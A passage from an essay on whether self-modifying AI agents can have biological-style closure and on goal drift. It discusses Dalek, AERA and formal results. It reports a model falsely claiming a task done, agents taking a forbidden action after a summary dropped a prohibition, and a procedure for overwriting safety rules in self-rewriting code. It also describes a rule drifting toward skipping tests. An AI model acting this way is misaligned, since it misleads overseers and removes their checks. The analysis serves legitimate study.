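Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training programs to produce new models, but leave this to future work. AI companies already do something similar with people involved. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

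If the estimate is roughly right, a considerable amount of Claude's output now goes into creating later versions of Claude. Some features of a new model probably depend on an earlier model's work, but the estimate doesn't show which features or how strongly.

A model that leads a quarter of the work may determine more or less than a quarter of the result. It could run hundreds of experiments on training speed while a few people decide what its successor should refuse. It could also write one scoring rule that shapes the successor's behaviour more than all those experiments. Some research never affects a released model. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so if Claude tends to overrate its contribution, the figure will be too high.

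Whether such a process is closed also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system consists only of successive models, the staff who set goals and approve training runs are external constraints. If it is the whole laboratory, the staff's decisions, the training code and the models are all inside it, and may well help to produce one another. But a laboratory could be closed in this sense even if its staff made every important decision, so its closure doesn't show how much the models determine about their successors.

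A company could find out more by applying the removal test to one behaviour, such as refusing to write malicious code. It would train a smaller model twice. The first run would use the examples, scoring rules and training code that an earlier model wrote for that behaviour, and the second would use replacements written by people who had not seen the originals.

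## Programs that carry and rebuild their own rules

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite their own code, but a human-written program still picks the parents, scores the offspring and starts each new agent. To take over that work, an agent would have to rebuild the machinery that builds it. In 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann found a way around the apparent circularity of machinery that must exist before it can make itself, and later designs for self-rebuilding programs use the same idea.

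### Von Neumann's automaton

A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the product, plus equipment to carry out the description. One would therefore expect every machine to build something simpler than itself, yet organisms have offspring as complex as they are. Von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, answers the puzzle with an imaginary machine that floats in a reservoir of spare parts. It has three components:

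- **A, the constructor**, builds any machine whose description it receives.
- **B, the copier**, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- **C, the controller**, has A build a machine from a description, has B copy the description, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

If the machine contains a description of A, B and C, it builds another A, B and C and gives them the same description. The offspring can then reproduce in the same way.

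A interprets the machine's description to build the offspring's body, and B copies the same description into the offspring. The description does not describe itself, since it would then have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann stresses that the steps happen in a definite order, so "no vicious circle is involved".

The description can also specify an extra part, F, that plays no role in reproduction. If the passage about F changes, the offspring has a different F and can still reproduce. A change to the passage about A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, von Neumann considered mere self-copying trivial, since crystals also copy themselves. He wanted to know what a machine needs for its descendants to become more complex through inherited changes.

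Most of today's self-modifying agents write only the equivalent of F. They add notes, prompts and tools, while people and the scaffold handle installation, copying and startup.

### A program that prints itself

The same double use of a description works in software. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a one-line program in the language Python. Slightly simplified, it reads:

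```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

Running this line prints exactly this line. The text in quotation marks, named c, is the description. The final command uses it both as a template with a gap in it, marked `%r`, and as the text that fills the gap. (The doubled percent sign comes out as a single one.)

The American logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, shows how general the trick is. For any procedure f that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), its own transformed version. For example, if f turns a text x into a program that prints x, then e prints its own text. If f turns x into a program that counts the letters in x, then e counts its own letters. In effect, a programmer can write code as if it already had its own full text.

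The proof is short:

1. For any program u, let d(u) be the text of a program that runs u on u's own text and then runs whatever program comes out.
2. Let v be a program that takes u and computes f(d(u)).
3. Let e be d(v). When e runs, it first runs v on v's own text. The result is f(d(v)), which is f(e), and e then runs that.

The theorem does not establish whether the program is useful or who wrote it. The program also still needs something to run it. The Python line, for example, prints its own text but does not produce the Python interpreter that runs it.

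### What complete self-modification requires

Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that revises itself. It simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, scores the result and outputs a new version. The limit is necessary because the theorem applies only to procedures that always finish. (Their equation, read literally, gives a program that behaves like its revised version. To get one that outputs the revision, f has to turn x into a program that prints the revision of x.)

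They prove that a program of this kind, which stores a description of its own working parts, can reach any program text whatever through a finite series of revisions. They also argue for the converse: a program that can deliberately rewrite any part of itself must have a description from which it can recover its whole code. This second result rests on two assumptions:

- **Self-containment.** Nothing outside the program supplies it with its own code.
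- **Directedness.** The program computes each change itself, from its code and its inputs. The inputs may include a reward from outside, but random damage and other people's edits don't count.

In the argument, the edit changes nothing, so the program must output a successor with exactly its own code. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else, so the program must store a description of its working parts and rebuild all its code from that, as the Python line does.

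This assumes that every revision is a complete new text. A program that overwrites one line in place doesn't need to be able to reproduce the others. Self-containment also excludes most coding agents, including Ouroboros, which can read their source code from files that the operating system keeps. Zhang and colleagues accept that such an agent needs no internal self-description, but they regard the agent as dependent on outside support. Their theorem therefore describes what a program would need without that support, but does not limit what an agent can do with a file system.

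They find that current models have only partial access to themselves. An agent can read and rewrite its scaffold, which is ordinary text, but it also depends on the model's weights. Gödel Agent, for example, rewrites the code that calls the model but does not change the model. A model without a scaffold consists only of its weights, which are far too numerous to fit into its input. Zhang and colleagues know of no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their weights. Experiments on whether models have special knowledge of themselves have had conflicting results. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. Another, covering 21 models, found no such advantage.

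Zhang and colleagues add that a model could describe its weights only approximately, because they are numbers, and that errors would build up with each revision. This argument is less convincing, because weights on a computer are a file, and an agent that runs an open model on its own machine could copy the file exactly without understanding any of it, as von Neumann's copier does. It would still lack the ability to work out which numbers to change to get a particular effect, but the theorem concerns only whether an agent can have a complete self-description, not whether it can use one.

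A program that rewrites its own rewriting machinery also has to avoid breaking down halfway. In the procedure Zhang and colleagues set out, the program stores the new machinery as inactive data, then redirects the starting point so that its next version runs the new machinery, and only then overwrites the old. This procedure can replace any part of the code, including any safety rule and the code that enforces it.

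### Rosen's equations

Robert Rosen's condition for life, that a system produces all its own efficient causes, leads to a similar circle. He called this closure to efficient causation and built it up from three equations:

B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = β(f)

*Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* explains the letters in terms of a cell. A stands for nutrients and f for the enzymes that turn them into B, the cell's metabolism. A repair process, Φ (the Greek letter phi), uses B to replace f as it wears out. As *Closing the Loop (2024)* points out, the system is still open at this stage because whatever causes Φ lies outside it. Adding β (beta) to produce Φ only moves the problem, since something must then produce β. Rosen ends the regress by having B do the work of β:

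Φ = B(f)

f makes B, B makes Φ, and Φ makes f. This requires B to be both a product and something that acts on f. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity (2017)* argues that, contrary to what Rosen suggested, nothing in the rest of the system guarantees this, and that it has to be an extra assumption. It is at least chemically possible for one molecule to be both product and catalyst. *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* describes a network of three interlocking cycles in which a molecule called STU helps S and T combine into ST, while another cycle makes STU to replace what is lost.

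The coding assistant's rule about what to record can serve as f, which turns the events of a session, A, into notes, B. When the assistant revises the rule based on its notes, Φ is whatever carries out the revision. In design (c), Φ includes the model's weights and the scaffold, and the notes produce neither. Design (c) therefore has closure of constraints but fails Rosen's stricter condition.

### Whether such a loop can be computed

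Rosen claimed that no computer program could model a system that meets his condition. According to Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, he argued that a program must represent each role of a part with a separate state. B as a product and B as a producer would then each need their own explanation, and the regress that Rosen had ended would start again.

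Mossio and colleagues reply with the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express everything a computer can compute. In it, any expression can serve as a function, as the input to a function or as a result. Writing a function next to its input, Rosen's equations become:

fA = B, ΦB = f, Bf = Φ

Replacing B and Φ by what they equal leaves a single equation for f:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

Let G be the function that takes any x to ((xA)x)(xA). The equation then reads f = Gf, so f must be an expression that G leaves unchanged. The lambda calculus has a standard operator, Y, that finds such an expression for any function, much as Kleene's theorem does for programs. So f = YG is a solution, and B and Φ follow from it. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems (2025)* accepts this solution.

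Rubin and colleagues consider the refutation of Rosen inconclusive because it allows computations that never finish. They are right that this particular solution never finishes, since expanding f gives an expression that begins with f, which has to be expanded in turn. They also argue that requiring every computation to finish would make the model uncomputable, because no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish (the halting problem).

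But nobody needs a procedure for every program to see that one particular program finishes. Three short Python functions satisfy Rosen's equations, and each of them finishes at once:

```
def f(x): return B
def B(x): return Phi
def Phi(x): return f
```

Given A, f returns B. Given B, Phi returns f, and given f, B returns Phi. So the equations alone do not rule out a program that halts. They also require little, since each function in this example ignores its input and all three exist before any of them runs. Three programs that each print the text of the next and then stop would imitate production better, and they can be written using the method behind the self-printing program.

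Other defenders of Rosen object that no computer can handle his definitions because they are impredicative, meaning that they define a thing by reference to a collection that includes it. Mossio and colleagues answer that Rosen defines the parts of his system through one another, which is ordinary recursion, and that some impredicative systems are computable anyway. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects to Rosen's assumptions, which treat living systems as if neither time nor material mattered.

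Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a model. Mossio and colleagues agree with Rosen that a running computer never makes its own hardware, and claim only that it can simulate closure. In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) say it is uncontroversial that an organism must make its own catalysts, and that the dispute is over Rosen's logic and his conclusions about simulation. The useful result for software agents is that programs can write one another in a circle. Whether such a circle is closed in the way an organism is depends partly on the hardware.

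### Dalek

*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes a working agent built on von Neumann's plan, with a constructor, a copier and a controller. All its parts are text. Von Neumann's plan also included F, an arbitrary machine that was copied along with the rest. Xie's F is a language model that writes new parts and a program that tests them, so the agent can add to its own description.

Xie wants to be able to make claims about such a machine that hold however long it runs and however often it changes. A demonstration can't establish this, but a proof by induction can. It shows that the first machine has a certain property and that every permitted change preserves it. Xie derives four obligations from this:

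1. **Host boundary.** Everything that can affect a claimed property belongs either to the machine or to a stated list of what the host computer provides.
2. **Construction language.** A finite set of basic parts and rules generates every legal machine.
3. **Admissible transitions.** The designer specifies the first machine and every operation that can alter a machine's make-up, and each operation turns a legal machine into a legal machine.
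4. **Rule heredity.** The machine's description includes the rules for producing a successor, so the machine can build them and pass them on.

The list in the first obligation is the host contract. In Dalek, it covers running programs, storing data, and sending and receiving messages. Nothing in the host is specific to constructors or offspring. A separate program called the runtime delivers messages between the machine's parts, carries out changes and keeps an append-only log. The runtime is part of the machine's description, so each offspring receives its own copy.

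Rule heredity avoids the circularity of a rule changing itself while in use, because the current rules stay fixed during a construction and any revised rules go into the successor. In Dalek, a machine's runtime can change only in its offspring. Other parts can change during the machine's own life. The machine installs a new controller, retires the old one, and can use the new one for its next offspring.

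| Part | Does an offspring inherit it? | When can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, constructor, copier and controller | Yes | During the machine's life |
| Program that calls the language model | Yes | During the machine's life |
| Runtime | Yes | Only in an offspring |
| Log of past events | No, it starts a new one | It only grows |
| Model's weights | No, only the means of reaching the model | When the model's provider changes them |
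| Host computer | No | When someone changes it |

Being "legal" is a weak guarantee, because a legal machine may have lost a tool, be unable to reproduce, or have a description that no longer matches its parts. The induction shows that the log remains readable and that changes go through the permitted operations, but not that the machine still works or behaves well.

### What Dalek's logs show

In the simplest test, a person asked the machine to write "hello" into a file and read it back. The machine had no tool for this, so the model wrote one. Two versions failed the tests and the third passed. The constructor installed it, and the machine used it to finish the task. The whole process took about ninety seconds. An offspring inherited an exact copy of the tool but not the file. In an earlier attempt, the model had written code for only that task, installed it without using it, and reported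 that the task was done. Changing a passage in the model's instructions corrected this.

In a harder test, the experimenter removed the controller, so requests for an offspring produced nothing. The experimenter then sent the model a specification of how a controller must respond, but not the old code. The model wrote a controller different from the original, and the constructor installed it. The machine then produced an offspring, which used the inherited controller to produce another. In this run, an agent rewrote part of the machinery that makes its successors.

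This comes close to a closed set of constraints. The program that calls the model helped to produce the controller. The controller directed the building of the offspring's constructor, which built a new copy of the program that calls the model. If successive copies count as one constraint, as a cell's successive enzymes do, the chain leads back to where it began. The test also removed the controller, as a claim of closure requires, and reproduction stopped. But the machine did not detect the loss or start the repair itself. The experimenter asked for the missing part and specified what it had to do, which makes the result weaker evidence of closure by López-Díaz and Gershenson's standard.

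The new controller needed permission to install parts, start offspring and shut the machine down. The model's program had none of these permissions, but it requested them for the controller, and the constructor granted them. Xie notes that the policy for approving such requests is written in the constructor's text. That text is part of the description, so a later version could be stricter or more permissive.

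In a more modest test of rule heredity, the experimenter wrote a new controller that changed the runtime in the offspring's description to add a harmless mark to every line of the log. The mark appeared in the offspring's and grandchild's logs but not in the parent's. This shows that a changed runtime can pass down a lineage and that machines using it can still reproduce. No language model took part, and Xie reports no run in which one wrote a new runtime.

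Two further tests concerned repair. In one, someone deleted the log of one group of parts, and the machine rebuilt the group from its description, though with an empty log. In the other, three machines found one another through an inherited protocol, and the experimenter shut one down. A neighbour detected the loss but failed to restart it because the model had written a command in the wrong format. A person diagnosed the error, the model rewrote the faulty part, and the neighbour then restarted the missing machine. Every test with a live model was run only once, so the logs show that these things can happen but not how often.

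### What remains outside

Dalek's host runs the programs, stores the files and carries the messages. The model's weights are also outside the machine, at a remote service. If the provider replaced the model without changing its address, a different model would write the parts for every machine in a lineage, and no machine's description would record the change.

The log is also incomplete, because it covers messages and changes to the machine's make-up but not files that a part reads or writes directly while it runs. Xie says explicitly that this boundary is not a sandbox. A tool that can write to any file could presumably overwrite the log or the runtime on disk, and the guarantees do not cover that case. The machine also can't recover if the part that receives construction requests dies without a replacement, because nobody can then ask the machine to install one.

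People supplied the tasks and specifications and judged whether a change was worth keeping. Xie suggests that a later version could carry its specification in its description and pass it on. One of the main external constraints would then become part of the system, and a successor could inherit an altered version of it.

An earlier project dealt with this risk by locking part of the system. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues describe the architecture, AERA, in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). AERA starts from a small "seed" of code written by its designers, builds models of itself and its surroundings, and adds or deletes components as it learns which ones work. Nivel and colleagues call this operational closure, meaning that the system maintains and reorganises its working parts through its own operation. A prototype learned to hold a real-time conversation with people by watching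 others do it.

The improvement is "bounded" partly because time, memory and knowledge are limited, and partly because Nivel and colleagues exclude some parts of the system from rewriting. These include the part that manages its motivations, since a system that could change that part might escape its designers' constraints. AERA therefore deliberately lacks the complete self-modification that Zhang and colleagues analyse. It stores its own goals but cannot rewrite them, whereas Dalek can rewrite nearly everything it carries but receives its goals from outside.

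## Whether software can have closure in the biological sense

If someone switches off Dalek's computer, Dalek's description stays on the disk, and Dalek can restart from it months later. A cell would soon fall apart if its chemistry stopped at body temperature. Several theoretical biologists conclude that software cannot be closed in the way an organism is, whatever loops a program contains.

### Constraints that decay

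Bich (2024) describes living systems as made of soft components that constantly degrade. A cell therefore exists only as long as it keeps using energy to repair itself, a condition philosophers call precariousness. Kauffman's cycle of work and constraints gives this condition a physical basis.

The coding assistant's notes stay on the disk whether or not the assistant runs. Other people build and maintain the chips and the power supply. The notes also hardly affect the flow of energy, since a computer uses about as much electricity to write "use npm" as to write "use pnpm".

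Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, propose a way to measure the difference. They compare how fast a system's state becomes unpredictable with the energy supply off (h_passive) and on (h_driven):

R = h_passive − h_driven

R is positive if the energy preserves order that the system would otherwise lose. A hard drive scores about zero, because its contents stay the same with or without power. A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas in which dust grains can form helical strings. It should score above zero, because the strings disperse as soon as the power stops. A simulation of the plasma, unlike the plasma itself, can be paused indefinitely.

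The measure is not yet reliable. Hinrichs and colleagues tested it on two standard models, a convection pattern driven from outside and a chemical pattern that maintains itself. The convection pattern scored +0.69 and the chemical pattern −0.69, the reverse of what they had predicted, so they claim no measured difference in closure. They also assign self-replicating computer programs a physical closure of zero, but this follows from how they set up the comparison, not from a measurement.

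The point about pausing is also too strong as a test for life, because clinics freeze human embryos for years and thaw them alive. A better test is whether something decays under its normal operating conditions when it stops working, as an organism does and stored text does not.

### Goals and parts supplied from outside

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that artificial "agents" only imitate agency, for three reasons:

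- **Self-manufacture.** An organism makes itself, which gives it a goal that nobody assigned, namely to stay alive. An algorithm gets its goals from people.
- **Embodiment.** A cell's genes specify the enzymes that read the genes, so its "software" helps to build its "hardware". Engineers design computers to keep the two apart.
- **Large and small worlds.** An organism has to work out which problems matter to it. An algorithm works with data and rules that people have already defined.

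Jaeger accepts that programs can reproduce the circular pattern of closure, for example in the lambda calculus, though he holds that an ordinary algorithm's instructions and computing environment stay fixed. That was a fair description of the language models of 2023, but it does not fit Ouroboros, which decides what to change in its own prompts and code.

Jaeger could reply that those decisions still trace back to training and to the operator's first instructions. But an organism's goals trace back to evolution, so an outside origin can't be what disqualifies the agent. The difference Jaeger needs is that the organism's goal is tied to its own survival, which makes the first argument depend on precariousness. The second argument holds up better, because nothing that Ouroboros writes builds the computer that runs it. (Jaeger also doubts that algorithms can match people on poorly defined problems.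 That is a claim about ability, and it has no bearing on who produces an agent's rules.)

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, call closure outside biology "highly unlikely". They reason that only a complex chemical network could harness energy well enough to maintain itself, and that such a network would already be nearly alive. They know of no clear non-biological examples "apart from abstract theoretical and computational models", and they do not discuss whether a running program might have closure.

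Another of their arguments applies more directly to software. A river digs the bed that channels it, but water would keep circulating between sea, cloud and rain even if the river never altered its bed. Mossio and Bich conclude that the water cycle modifies an outside constraint but does not produce the conditions of its own existence. Likewise, the coding assistant would still run if it had never written any of CLAUDE.md.

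This shows that the assistant's existence does not depend on the rules it writes, but those rules could still produce one another. The river and its bed involve only one constraint, the bed, whereas the assistant's rule and its notes are two constraints that can each help produce the other.

Rubin and colleagues call lasting memory, tools and feedback in agents "engineered approximations of closure", on the grounds that the loops do not regenerate the constraints that make them possible. This is true of computers, training procedures and power, but not of every constraint. Dalek's language model wrote a new controller that the machine needed in order to reproduce, although a person had to ask for it.

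### Four conditions for agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four conditions that discussions of agency often run together:

- **Autonomy.** The system produces and maintains the constraints it needs to continue, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings. A hurricane has order but doesn't maintain its constraints in this way.
- **Goal-directedness.** The system tends towards states in which it can continue to exist. A target that somebody else has set does not count.
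- **Agency.** The system adjusts how it deals with its surroundings in light of what may happen, and it maintains whatever allows it to anticipate. A thermostat fails, because its designer chose what it measures and controls.
- **Open-endedness.** The system can change what it senses, what it can do and what is relevant to it. Adjusting settings within a fixed range is not enough.

A system can meet some of these conditions without the others. For instance, chemists have made tiny compartments that grow and multiply, but López-Díaz and Gershenson do not count them as agents.

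They also compare kinds of system on four underlying features. The table gives some of their entries, which they offer as hypotheses to test. "Partly" means the feature depends on a host, outside support or the context.

| System | Exchanges matter and energy | Produces its own constraints | Parts serve its own continued existence | Can revise its own instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained language model on its own | Partly | No | Partly | No |
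| Virus outside a host | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Adaptive machine with a body | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Protocell (a simple precursor of a cell) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Living cell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The language model lacks closure because it does not make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, training, sensors or standards of success. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not think this limits artificial systems in general. In their view, closure does not depend on any particular material, and a language model could be part of a larger system that repaired its own equipment. The candidate for agency would be the whole system, not the model. They suggest the name "neomachine" for a constructed system that partly produces its own means of sensing and acting. Xenobots, which researchers build from living cells, are candidates, but their entries are mostly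 question marks.

They also distinguish between making things and passing on an organisation. A factory can build robots without being autonomous, whereas a reproducing organism gives its offspring what they need to maintain themselves. Dalek is somewhere in between, because its offspring inherit the machinery for building further offspring but not a computer to run it on.

The table has no row for an agent that rewrites its prompt and memory. A model on its own is closest to the frozen chatbot, design (a). Design (c), in which memory and prompt produce each other, would presumably do better in the last column. Whether it would do better on closure depends on the kind of closure. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat closure of constraints, Rosen's closure to efficient causation and semantic closure as descriptions of one property, but their claim is about organisms, and in software the three are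 separate properties.

As the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee defined it, a system has semantic closure when its stored symbols help build whatever interprets them, as genes help build the machinery that reads genes. The coding assistant's notes affect what the model writes next, but they don't help build the model that reads them. Design (c) therefore has closure of constraints but not semantic closure.

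López-Díaz and Gershenson propose an index of semantic closure:

SCI = Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The sum runs over the system's interpreters, the parts that turn signals into action. For each interpreter, w is how much it matters to the system's survival, a is 1 if the system itself produces or maintains it, and b is 1 if disturbing it disrupts the link between sensing and acting. Both a and b are 0 when their respective conditions aren't met.

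Suppose the assistant has three interpreters: the model (w = 8), the scaffold's code (w = 1) and a script it wrote to search test logs (w = 1). All three make a difference, but the assistant produced only the script, so the index is 1/10, or 0.1. If the assistant also retrained its model on examples it had written, and someone counted that as producing the model, the index would rise to 0.9. The result depends almost entirely on whether training data are a constraint or raw material, which is disputed.

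The weights raise another difficulty, because survival has a fairly clear meaning for a bacterium but not for a coding assistant. An investigator could measure success at tasks instead, but then the standard would come from the user.

### What a test of closure has to specify

López-Díaz and Gershenson treat closure as a hypothesis about a stated target, so anyone applying their test must first choose what to explain. One could choose two different targets for the same assistant over the same three months.

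The assistant's continued running does not show closure, because it depends on electricity, chips and weights that all come from outside. If any of them fails, the assistant cannot restore it.

The second target is the content of the assistant's rule about what to record after a failed build. The investigator removes the notes and the rule in turn to test whether each affects the other. If they do, and the assistant can rebuild either one from the other, the claim of closure has some support. Electricity is still necessary, but it doesn't determine the rule's content, because it would power any other rule equally well.

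López-Díaz and Gershenson also ask for controls for common causes, and they hold that no single experiment is decisive. For the assistant, one common cause to check is the user, whose repeated complaints about payment failures could shape both the notes and the rule. The two would then seem to depend on each other even if neither influenced the other.

### Replies to the case against

One reply is that every closed system relies on external constraints, as Montévil and Mossio themselves hold. The dusty plasma supports this reply. Its strings need a voltage and a gas flow from laboratory equipment, but Hinrichs and colleagues still credit it with closure of constraints, though not with Rosen's stricter kind. Dependence on power supplied by someone else therefore can't rule out closure by itself.

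Even with this reply, the assistant is not much like an organism. A cell's own constraints do most of the rebuilding in the cell. In the assistant, the model and the hardware do nearly all the processing, and the notes only influence the output. The formal definition sets no threshold for how much a closed set must contribute, so it classes both as closed despite this large difference.

Defenders of software closure can also correctly point out that the formal conditions mention dependence and time scales but not metabolism, and López-Díaz and Gershenson agree that closure does not require living material. But the conditions require one constraint to produce or maintain another, and most stored text needs no maintenance. A cell keeps needing ribosomes because its enzymes decay. The assistant's rule needed the notes only during the session in which the assistant wrote it, and the rule would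 remain if someone deleted the notes afterwards.

Closure among files therefore lasts only while the agent keeps revising them. When a model in Stroganov's experiment declared convergence, its last prompt survived, but no process was still producing it. An agent keeps its rules after it stops revising them, unlike an organism, which loses its constraints when it stops producing them. This difference is serious, and dropping the requirement that production continue would not help, because it would make the definition even more permissive than Garson already thinks it is.

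A further reply is that software constraints do wear out in their own way. A note to use pnpm becomes wrong when the team switches to another package manager. Companies withdraw models. Scaffolds condense long transcripts into summaries, and *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes agents that took a forbidden action after a summary kept the task but omitted the prohibition.

These losses are real, but they mostly differ from decay. An outdated note is intact and still affects the agent, but it is no longer useful. Overwriting and summarising happen because the agent or its scaffold is running, so the text is safest when nothing runs. Disks do eventually fail, but people usually make the backups, rather than the agent.

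An experimenter can make an agent's continued activity depend on what it does, as the OpenLife researchers did with their agents' budgets. But the researchers imposed that rule, and a stored file doesn't disappear on its own when a budget reaches zero. By López-Díaz and Gershenson's standard, this is closer to a goal assigned from outside than to one that arises from the agent's own organisation.

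### Interests and the source of rules

Much of this dispute combines two claims. One is that an agent has interests, or a life of its own, so things can go well or badly for it. The other is that the agent, rather than its designer, is now the source of its operative rules.

Precariousness matters mainly to whether an agent has interests. For Mossio and Bich, an organism must behave in certain ways or cease to exist, and these conditions of existence are its norms. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran 2026) similarly traces the most basic kind of agent to a protocell that interacts with its surroundings to stay alive. If interests arise this way, the agents discussed so far have none, because their files stay intact when the agents stop running. Someone who thinks interests depend on feeling would need different evidence to decide whether these agents have any.

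Where an agent's rules come from is a separate question from whether the agent has interests. A sheepdog has interests, but a shepherd taught it many of the rules it works by. The coding assistant may have no interests and still follow a rule about payment tests that no person wrote, requested or read.

| Finding | Does the agent have interests? | Has the source of its rules moved to the agent? |
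|---|---|---|
| Its files survive without any work | Evidence against, if interests require precariousness | No bearing |
| Other people supply the hardware and power | Weak evidence against | No bearing, unless they also influence what the rules say |
| People set its objective or score its results | Evidence against, if interests require goals of its own | Evidence against, to the extent that the objective or score decides which rules survive |
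| The weights would produce the rule without any notes | No bearing | Evidence against, if people trained the weights |
| The deleted rule returns with the notes in place, but not without them | No bearing | Evidence for, if the agent wrote the notes unprompted |

The biological case against software closure is therefore strongest when it concerns interests. The most relevant objections about the source of rules are that the agent's objectives come from outside and that its weights influence the rules it writes. Removal tests can examine both. If a user deletes the assistant's rule about payment tests, whether the assistant has interests bears on whether the deletion harms it, while the source of the rule bears on whether the rule will be back the following week.

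## Goal stability under self-produced constraints

Closure doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps the same aims, because its definition puts no condition on what any of the constraints contains. Removal tests could show that the coding assistant's notes and its rule about failed builds produce each other, and that they still do a year later, without showing that the assistant's aims have stayed the same.

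The rule began as "note what the tests missed" and became "note which payment test was missing". The next batch of notes might mention that the payment tests slow every release, so the assistant changes the rule to "note which tests delayed the release". Notes about delays could then lead to a rule about which tests to skip. Each version would still come from notes shaped by the previous one, but the rule's purpose would have changed from catching faults to dropping tests.

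An agent can also have goal stability without closure. The frozen chatbot's prompt stays the same because nothing rewrites it. If the assistant wrote "never edit this file again" and complied, it would preserve its rule but end the closure, because nothing would be producing the rule any longer. Closure rules out a constraint only if its content would stop the constraints from producing one another.

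This limit is tighter in an organism, because an enzyme that changes too much stops working and the cell may die. The assistant's files can persist with almost any content, as long as the scaffold can load them. Living things do still change over their history, and *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) treats this change as a separate level of the problem from self-production.

### Organizations that create new goals

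Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as an attractor, a condition that a system returns to after a disturbance. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, develop this idea with chemical organization theory, which describes a system as a set of substances, called species, and the reactions among them. It relies on two definitions:

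- **Closed.** The reactions that can occur among the species in the set produce no species outside it. If a and b react to form c, the set {a, b} is not closed.
- **Self-maintaining.** There is some way to run every reaction in the set that leaves no species with less than it had at the start.

"Closed" here means that nothing new appears, which differs from closure of constraints. A set that is both closed and self-maintaining is an organization.

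The second definition involves amounts. In the reactions 2a → b and b → a, each species is produced from the other, but two units of a eventually yield only one, so the stock shrinks. If the first reaction is a → b instead, running each reaction once restores both amounts, and {a, b} is an organization.

This small organization shows how a goal can change while the system persists. If there are twelve units in total and both reactions run equally fast per unit, the amounts settle at six each, and they return to that ratio if someone adds more of either. If a → b then runs twice as fast, the amounts settle at four of a and eight of b. The set {a, b} is an organization in both cases, but the ratio it returns to has changed.

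Busseniers and colleagues distinguish such a change in speeds from a change in amounts and from a structural change, which adds or removes species or reactions. An agent that writes a new kind of rule is making a structural change. The 2021 paper calls for attention to the "constant creation of goals", but its model mostly describes systems that maintain their current state. CLEA's *How to change autonomously* (2023), a seminar announcement from a research centre in Brussels, notes that the model assumes this is a system's main objective, although people also feel autonomous when they break a bad habit or drop a goal they have reached.

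Busseniers et al. (2026) define a system as autonomous if it generates constraints that in turn shape how it generates constraints. They use chemical organization theory to extend closure of constraints to systems that generate new constraints. They conclude that autonomy consists in coordinating many changing goals and processes, rather than maintaining one main goal as in earlier models. On this view, a self-organized system that keeps a fixed goal is the static version of an autonomous one.

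On this account, a change in an agent's goals does not show that its autonomy has failed. Coordination concerns how the goals fit together at a given time, and two rules can keep adapting to each other while both move away from where they started. A designer who wants the original goals to last needs something other than coordination to preserve them.

Organisms may have a lasting basis for their passing goals. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe goals as transient but nest them within the organism's maintenance of itself. Rama, in *Autonomy and Development*, doubts that self-maintenance covers everything organisms aim at and argues that embryonic development needs a separate explanation. An agent whose files stay intact whatever their contents lacks even self-maintenance as a lasting basis for its goals.

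### A small model of drift

A simple calculation shows how much an anchor matters. Let one number stand for a goal, such as how strongly the assistant favours speed over thoroughness, and let it start at zero. Each self-edit adds a random step with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The variances of independent steps add up, so after t edits the variance is

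tσ²

It grows without limit, although no single edit was meant to move the goal anywhere.

Now suppose that each edit first pulls the number back towards an outside reference, also at zero, by a fraction k of the distance. A fraction 1 − k of the old deviation remains, and the new step is added:

Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)²Vₜ + σ²

The variance stops growing when Vₜ₊₁ equals Vₜ, which happens at

V = σ² / (k(2 − k))

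| Pull-back per edit (σ = 1) | Variance after 100 edits | Typical distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 43.5 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

A 10% correction removes most of the drift. Even a 1% correction puts an upper limit on the drift, though it takes a few hundred edits to approach that limit.

The model leaves out systematic bias. If each edit also moves the goal by an amount b in one direction, the goal's average position after t edits is bt without the pull toward the reference, and settles at b/k with it. With b = 0.2, the average position after 100 edits is 20 without the pull and 2 with a 10% pull. The pull limits the drift caused by bias but doesn't remove it. Bias matters because known pressures on agents often have a direction, such as a score that rewards finishing tasks but not caution.

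It also leaves out self-correction. An agent could keep a copy of its original rule and pull each revision back towards it. The same formula would apply without a person involved, provided that the agent's edits never change the copy. If they do, the goal stays close to the copy, but both drift away from the original rule. The reference can therefore be inside the agent, as long as the agent can't edit it. The weights may serve as the reference in an agent that can't retrain its model, as they probably did for the values that kept returning in Stroganov's experiment.

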